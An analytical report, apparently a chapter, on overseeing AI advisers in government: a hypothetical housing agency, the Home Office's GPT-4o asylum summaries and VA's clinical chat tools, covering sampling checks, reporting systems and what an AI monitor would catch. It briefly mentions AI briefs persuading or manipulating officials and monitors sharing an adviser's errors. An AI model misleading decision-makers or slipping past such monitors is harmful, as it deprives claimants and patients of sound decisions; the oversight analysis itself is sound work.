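Some errors eventually have visible effects, regardless of what is in the brief. If the agency wrongly refuses to repair a roof, the roof may fail. Suppose 5% of homes that the agency rightly refused need emergency repairs within a year, compared with 30% of those it wrongly refused. Suppose also that it refuses 2,000 of the 4,000 applications with old deeds, including all 400 with misread deeds. About 200 of these 2,000 homes would need emergency repairs, compared with about 106 in an average group of 2,000 refused homes. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, even if the agency compared 50 types of application.

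Matching refusals to councils' repair records might cost $20,000 a year, much less than reading briefs. But the result comes a year late, after the families have lived with the damage. The result may also have an innocent explanation, since homes with old deeds tend to have old roofs, so inspectors would need to open some of the files before blaming the adviser. Outcomes are even less useful for finding wrongful approvals, because a newly repaired roof doesn't show whether the old one needed repair.

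Deciding some cases without AI gives a quicker comparison. Government Communications recommends regularly comparing decisions made with AI to decisions made by people alone. Comparing overall refusal rates would be impractical here, because the 1,000 bad briefs could shift the agency's rate by at most one percentage point, and detecting a gap that small takes about 39,000 cases in each group. It is much more efficient to have two officials decide the same cases, one with the brief and one with only the file, and then examine their disagreements.

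Suppose the agency does this for 1,000 random applications, at $100 for each extra decision. About 10 of them will have bad briefs, and the monitor will have cleared four or five of those. But if two officials reading the same file disagree 10% of the time anyway, sorting through more than 100 disagreements to find them will cost about $5,000 more. This is twice as expensive as the random review for the same number of cases. Its advantage is that the second official never sees the brief, so a persuasive sentence in it can't mislead them.

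The comparison also keeps some people in practice. The toolkit lists the loss of skills that humans might need to retain among the risks of adopting AI. If every caseworker learned about old deeds from the adviser's briefs, eventually no reviewer at the agency could notice the adviser's mistakes about those deeds. At 40 decisions a day, about 11 officials can handle 100,000 applications a year, so 1,000 cases without AI would give each of them about 90. The agency could use the planted errors to test whether that is enough to keep someone good at reading deeds.

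## Judging two government arrangements: asylum case summaries and veterans' clinical notes

The British Home Office and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) both give staff AI tools that condense what a person has said into a text that somebody acts on. The text is a summary of an asylum interview at the Home Office and often a clinical note at VA. Neither department is known to have used an AI monitor, so any checking fell to people. An overseer can ask the same questions about both: who inspects the AI's work, how much of it and by what standard, whether the people affected know about the AI, where they could complain, and whether the checks are independent of the adviser.

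### The Home Office's two tools

A Home Office caseworker interviews each asylum claimant, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises the transcript for whoever decides the claim. The Asylum Policy Search tool answers caseworkers' questions about a claimant's country using the department's country reports. Both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which is based on a six-month investigation by Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation. All asylum caseworkers have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summary tool since April 2026.

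Both tools write new text, so either could leave out a fact that matters. The search tool is easier to check, because it gives references and caseworkers are supposed to open the full country report. The summary tool gave no page references in its pilot, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) explains that the designers left them out to keep the tool technically simple.

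### From checking every summary to checking 203

The Home Office piloted the summary tool for two eight-week periods in 2024. Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it, and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. In effect, the pilot tested the tool combined with police-patrol oversight of every summary.

In the pilot, caseworkers with summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less to review a transcript, and reviewers upheld similar proportions of decisions made with and without the tool. But because the specialists had already removed the bad summaries they found, this comparison is weak evidence of how a bad summary affects a decision. It was also small, with 334 logged cases in the group using the tool and 95 in the other. If about half of the decisions met the standard, and reviewers had checked every case, the pilot would have had an 80% chance of detecting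 a difference only if it was about 16 percentage points or more. Reviewers checked only a sample, so the difference would have had to be even larger.

The Home Office recommended continuous monitoring in any wider rollout. Once the tool was in general use, specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports from the department's disclosures that 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. Specialists then further reviewed 56 summaries that had failed or raised concerns, and failed 30 of them.

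| | Pilot, 2024 | General use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203, or very roughly 0.3% |
| Grounds for rejecting a summary | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a score of 2 or below for factual consistency |
| Share rejected | 9% | 22% initially, 15% after further review |

Open Rights Group concludes that the error rate is higher than in the pilot. This is probably right, although the two standards differ. In the pilot, missing information was enough for a summary to be removed. The 2026 form also has a relevance score, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone can't fail a summary. A summary that omitted a claimant's arrest could pass if it was otherwise accurate and the specialist still found it useful. But an accurate summary can fail under the 2026 standard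 for being unhelpful.

The gap is probably not due to chance. If the 203 summaries were a random sample, a 15% failure rate would suggest a true rate between about 11% and 20%, though the pilot's 9% has a margin of error too. A bigger uncertainty is how specialists chose the 203. If they started with summaries that looked doubtful, the 15% would overstate the failure rate for summaries in general.

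The 0.3% figure is rougher still, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* shows that the percentage assumes 70,000 cases in four months. That total comes from an average of about 17,500 cases a month. But Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, told Parliament in *Asylum* that the tool became operational only on 27 April. Counting from that date gives about 55,000 cases and a share of 0.4%. Many of those cases may not have needed a summary, but even if only one in ten did, specialists checked less than 4% of the summaries.

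A sample of 203 summaries is large enough to reveal a common fault, no matter how small a share of the total it is, but checking it does almost nothing to protect claimants whose summaries were not sampled. If the sample was typical, between 15% and 22% of all summaries were unfit by the department's own standard, and nearly all of those went to caseworkers unchecked.

### The checks around the summary

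A member of Parliament asked how the Home Office kept inaccurate or incomplete summaries away from caseworkers. Norris replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that the department's quality checks cover whether they have considered every document. Neither safeguard involves checking the summary, so the department relies on the caseworker to notice any errors or omissions in it.

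Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved were minutes of reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This goes a little too far, because caseworkers who already know the outline of a story may read faster without missing anything. The percentages imply that they spent about 49 minutes on a transcript with a summary and 72 without one. But they may also have skimmed pages that the summary made seem unimportant, and the pilot could not distinguish between the two. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed afterward thought the summary had influenced their decisions, though they may have been influenced without noticing, like the book buyers in the persuasion experiment.

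Caseworkers also have reasons to hurry. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, John Tuckett (2026), the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, calculates that only 54% of asylum decisions in the year to October 2025 met the quality standard, against a target of 75%. The Home Office, whose work his office inspects, puts the figure at 62%. About 84% of the caseworkers who answered the inspectors' survey believed that senior managers put quantity before quality. The summary tool was not yet in general use, so it can't have caused these results, but careful reading was already under pressure when it was introduced.

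The human quality checks were weak too. Technical specialists assess caseworkers' decisions, and senior caseworkers are supposed to recheck the specialists' assessments. In the year to October 2025, only 38% of these rechecks on decisions had a satisfactory result, and some offices were not doing them. The result was even worse the year before, when the pilot took place. The pilot's finding that summaries did not affect decision quality therefore depends on an unreliable measure of quality.

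Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Even if the tool had written only 5,500 summaries and 15% were unfit, caseworkers would have reported fewer than one in a hundred of the unfit ones. Illingworth takes the low number as evidence that the inbox misses bad summaries, rather than that the summaries are good. This fits the *AI Watchdog* experiment, in which people seldom flagged manipulation.

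The search tool is now inspected even less. In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it, but by August the next minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing was over. The Home Office logs the questions caseworkers ask the tool, so it has the material it would need to resume testing.

### What a claimant can do

The Home Office does not tell claimants that it has used AI on their case. They can correct the record of their interview, but they can't see or correct the summary, as Open Rights Group pointed out in an earlier briefing. So the person best able to spot a missing fact can't check the summary for one. A legal opinion commissioned by the group concluded that the department's approach was probably unlawful, partly because people have a right to correct inaccurate personal data.

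A refused claimant can usually appeal to a tribunal. Unlike the invented agency's applicants, claimants have a record of what they said, so a lawyer can compare it with the refusal and notice that the refusal doesn't address an important fact. But the lawyer can't tell whether the caseworker overlooked the fact or never saw it because the summary left it out. Tuckett also found that the Home Office had no regular feedback from tribunal hearings about the quality of the decisions under appeal, so a successful appeal could correct one decision without leading anyone to correct the tool.

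Claimants who receive asylum by mistake have no reason to appeal. In the late summer of 2025, a Home Office team examined 47 of 348 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 lacked enough evidence and were therefore likely to be incorrect. These decisions had nothing to do with the summary tool, but they show the kind of error that a patrol can find and that claimants will never report.

### How the failures came to light

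The Home Office case involved both kinds of oversight. The department's own specialists, acting as a small police patrol, found the failing summaries. Parliament and the public learned of them because Open Rights Group raised the alarm. Two members of Parliament helped by submitting eleven written questions, and campaigners sent ten freedom of information requests, five of which the department refused on grounds of cost. McCubbins and Schwartz had such procedures in mind when they described fire alarms. But without the 203 checks, Open Rights Group could have complained about little more than secrecy.

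Open Rights Group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, so it is an interested party in Cameron and Gordon's sense. Its main figures are easy to believe because they come from the Home Office, but its choice of figures calls for more caution. For instance, it points out that the monthly number of initial asylum decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. This is a fair reply to ministers who say the tools make the system more efficient, but it doesn't show that the tools slowed the system down. Staff turnover could also be a cause, since Tuckett found that caseworkers were leaving at a rate of 42% a year.

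The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy. It also said that it regularly monitors the tools and will publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). This reply doesn't address the finding about failed summaries, because a caseworker who makes the decision can still be misled by one. The department has no plans for an independent audit because, it says, the tools are still at an early stage. But Tuckett's office has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its 2027 inspections, so the alarm may lead to the first independent patrol of the summary tool.

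### VA's chat tools

VA, which runs a health service for American veterans, lets staff enter patient information into two general-purpose chat tools: VA GPT, which it built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician can paste in material about a patient, ask for a note or summary, and copy the result into the patient's medical record.

VA's Inspector General, who investigates the department and also reports to Congress, began a review in October 2025. In January 2026, the office's short memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned that the health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of these tools. The office published its full findings that June in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

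VA could not measure how much clinical work staff did with the tools, so the inspectors relied on an app where staff had shared 135 prompts, or instructions for a chat tool. The inspectors classed 79 as clinical, of which 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summaries and 6 for something else. Staff who share prompts are probably keener on AI than most, so the list is better evidence of what people use the tools for than of how often they use them. Interest was wide, as one of VA's discussion sites about the tools had almost 11,000 active users in 90 days.

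VA already had rules for a very similar product. Its Ambient AI Scribe, which is still in a pilot, listens to a medical appointment and drafts the note. VA classed the scribe as high-impact, a federal category for AI that can significantly affect matters such as health. The category requires testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a way to appeal, and consultation with users and the public. VA did not put the chat tools in this category, so these requirements did not apply to them, even when clinicians used them to write the same kind of note.

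VA's AI leaders defended the decision by comparing the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors called this analogy flawed because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes something new. Their objection seems right, and it suggests that an overseer should classify an AI adviser by how staff use it rather than by what its maker designed it for. One leader told the inspectors that federal guidance was to push risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level". At VA that meant the individual clinician, much as the Home Office relies on the individual caseworker.

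The inspectors cite a study by Elham Asgari and colleagues rather than measuring error rates at VA. In that study, 1.5% of AI output in clinical documentation was invented, and 44% of the inventions were serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care. The AI also left out 3.5% of the sentences that contained relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were serious. Serious inventions therefore made up about 0.7% of the output, and serious omissions about 0.6% of the relevant sentences. A clinician who rereads the draft soon after seeing the patient has a good chance of noticing an invented symptom, but would have to remember a missing one without a prompt.

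### A reporting system with no place for AI

VA already had a fire-alarm system, through which staff file about 180,000 reports a year about medical errors and near misses. The reporting form had no category for AI, and when the inspectors searched the reports for any mention of it, they found none.

These reports are weak evidence of safety, because a patient safety manager may classify an event by what happened to the patient, without knowing that AI wrote the note that led to it. VA also had no way to identify AI-written notes afterwards. If 180,000 random reports contained no AI-related errors, the true rate would almost certainly be below one in 60,000, but VA could not establish that these reports contained none. In the terms of Felstiner and colleagues, VA's staff constantly named harms but could not blame the adviser for any of them.

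VA's National Center for Patient Safety had asked in 2025 for an AI category on the form, which VA shares with the Defense Department, but got no formal decision. The teams that introduced the chat tools had not involved the center, and the center's AI lead could recall only one meeting with the health service's digital office about AI.

The Inspector General did not report whether clinicians tell veterans about the tools. A veteran who reads their record might notice a mistake, but if they asked later whether AI had written the note, VA would have no reliable way to find out.

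A police patrol found these problems. The VA Office of Inspector General lists the review as one that Congress required, and no complaint about a bad note seems to have prompted it. The inspectors read policies, messages and minutes and interviewed leaders, but did not compare a sample of AI-written notes with what patients had said. This made the patrol fast. The inspectors issued a public warning three months after they began, despite a government shutdown that stopped work for more than three weeks. It also meant that they found missing safeguards rather than injured patients. VA has no measured failure rate. The Home Office has one for its summary tool, but that tool has had no independent inspection like VA's.

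The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence, and checked its output against the sources. This kind of check catches made-up statements better than omissions, but the risk to this review is probably small because its main findings are simple facts that VA did not dispute.

### What VA promised

VA accepted two of the three recommendations outright and accepted "in principle" the other, which was to define which clinical uses are allowed and who oversees them. The target date for all three is April 2027, 15 months after the first warning. VA promised guidance that would require tests before deployment, ongoing monitoring, training and "transparency mechanisms", with penalties for inappropriate use. The patient safety center will work to add an AI category to the reporting form and teach staff to recognise events that involve AI. VA gave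 the center a seat on one of its AI committees soon after the January warning.

The penalties could discourage reporting, because a clinician who suspects that an AI-written note contributed to an error might have to admit to using the tool improperly. The inspectors cite the Joint Commission, which accredits VA's hospitals and whose guidance recommends voluntary, blinded reporting of AI-related events.

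The new category will also achieve little if the person filing a report doesn't know that AI wrote the note. Labeling each AI-written note would help more, and it would let inspectors draw a random sample. VA's plan leaves open whether its transparency mechanisms will include labels. The tools have also changed since the review. Copilot Chat could not search the web then, but VA has since reported that it can, so tests of the earlier version might no longer apply.

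### What an AI monitor would have added

At the Home Office, an AI monitor could have compared every summary with its transcript, listed facts that seemed to be missing, and given the caseworker the page numbers. Bad summaries seem to be common there, so a larger share of the monitor's flags would be right than at the housing agency. If 150 of every 1,000 summaries were unfit, a monitor with the invented rates would flag 135 of those and 17 sound ones, so 89% of its flags would be right, compared with 31% at the housing agency. With the rates that Yang and colleagues measured for Gemini-2.5-Flash, it would flag 114 unfit summaries and 153 sound ones, so about 43% of its flags would be right, compared with 4%. The real rates could be quite different.

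The Home Office would first have to decide what counts as a failure. If all 45 summaries that failed initially were among the 56 that specialists reviewed again, at least 15 of the 45 did not fail the second time. Specialists who disagree this often can't give a monitor a clear standard. If the monitor's instructions copied the present form, a serious omission alone would still not fail a summary.

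VA would have gained less from a monitor because nobody could have told it which notes to read. The monitor would have had to work inside the chat tool, which holds the clinician's request, the pasted material and the draft together. Keeping those records and labelling the finished notes would cost less than a monitor and let people inspect a sample themselves.

Nobody has tested a monitor on either department's work, so we can only infer which errors it would share with the adviser. Invented dates and names are the least likely shared errors, because a monitor can look for them in the transcript. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and a leading model from late 2026 would probably catch many of its obvious mistakes.

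The monitor would be more likely to share errors that begin in the source material. Tuckett's inspectors found interviews in which caseworkers asked claimants to keep their answers short or failed to explore important facts. A monitor that compared the summary with such an interview's transcript would find nothing wrong. If a country report was out of date, the search tool would repeat its mistake, and a monitor with the same report would approve the answer. At VA, a monitor without web access could have relied on the same outdated medical knowledge as the chat tools.

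Both systems could also misjudge what matters. A claimant might mention a cousin's political party once, in a long answer about something else. Whether that detail is crucial depends on the country and the claim, so the monitor could overlook it as easily as the adviser.

### Finding out whether anyone was harmed

The published evidence doesn't show whether a bad summary has changed an asylum decision or an AI-written note has hurt a patient, and the departments themselves may not know.

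The Home Office could start with the 45 summaries that failed. Comparing the refusal rate in those cases with the rate in the 139 that passed would be quick, but if about half of all claims end in refusal, it would reliably detect only a gap of at least about 24 percentage points. A better test would be to have another caseworker decide the 45 claims from the full evidence, without seeing the summary or the original decision. At the pilot's pace of 72 minutes each, reading the transcripts would take about 54 hours. Doing the same for 45 of the cases whose summaries passed would show how often two caseworkers disagree even when the summary has passed. The department could then reopen any refusal that looked wrong.

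VA has no list of failed notes to start from. It could run the 56 shared note-writing prompts on invented appointments, where it would know every fact the note should contain, and count what the tools added or left out. It would then have an error rate for those prompts within weeks. To check the notes that clinicians have already copied into patients' records, it would first have to find out which ones AI wrote, perhaps by asking the clinicians.
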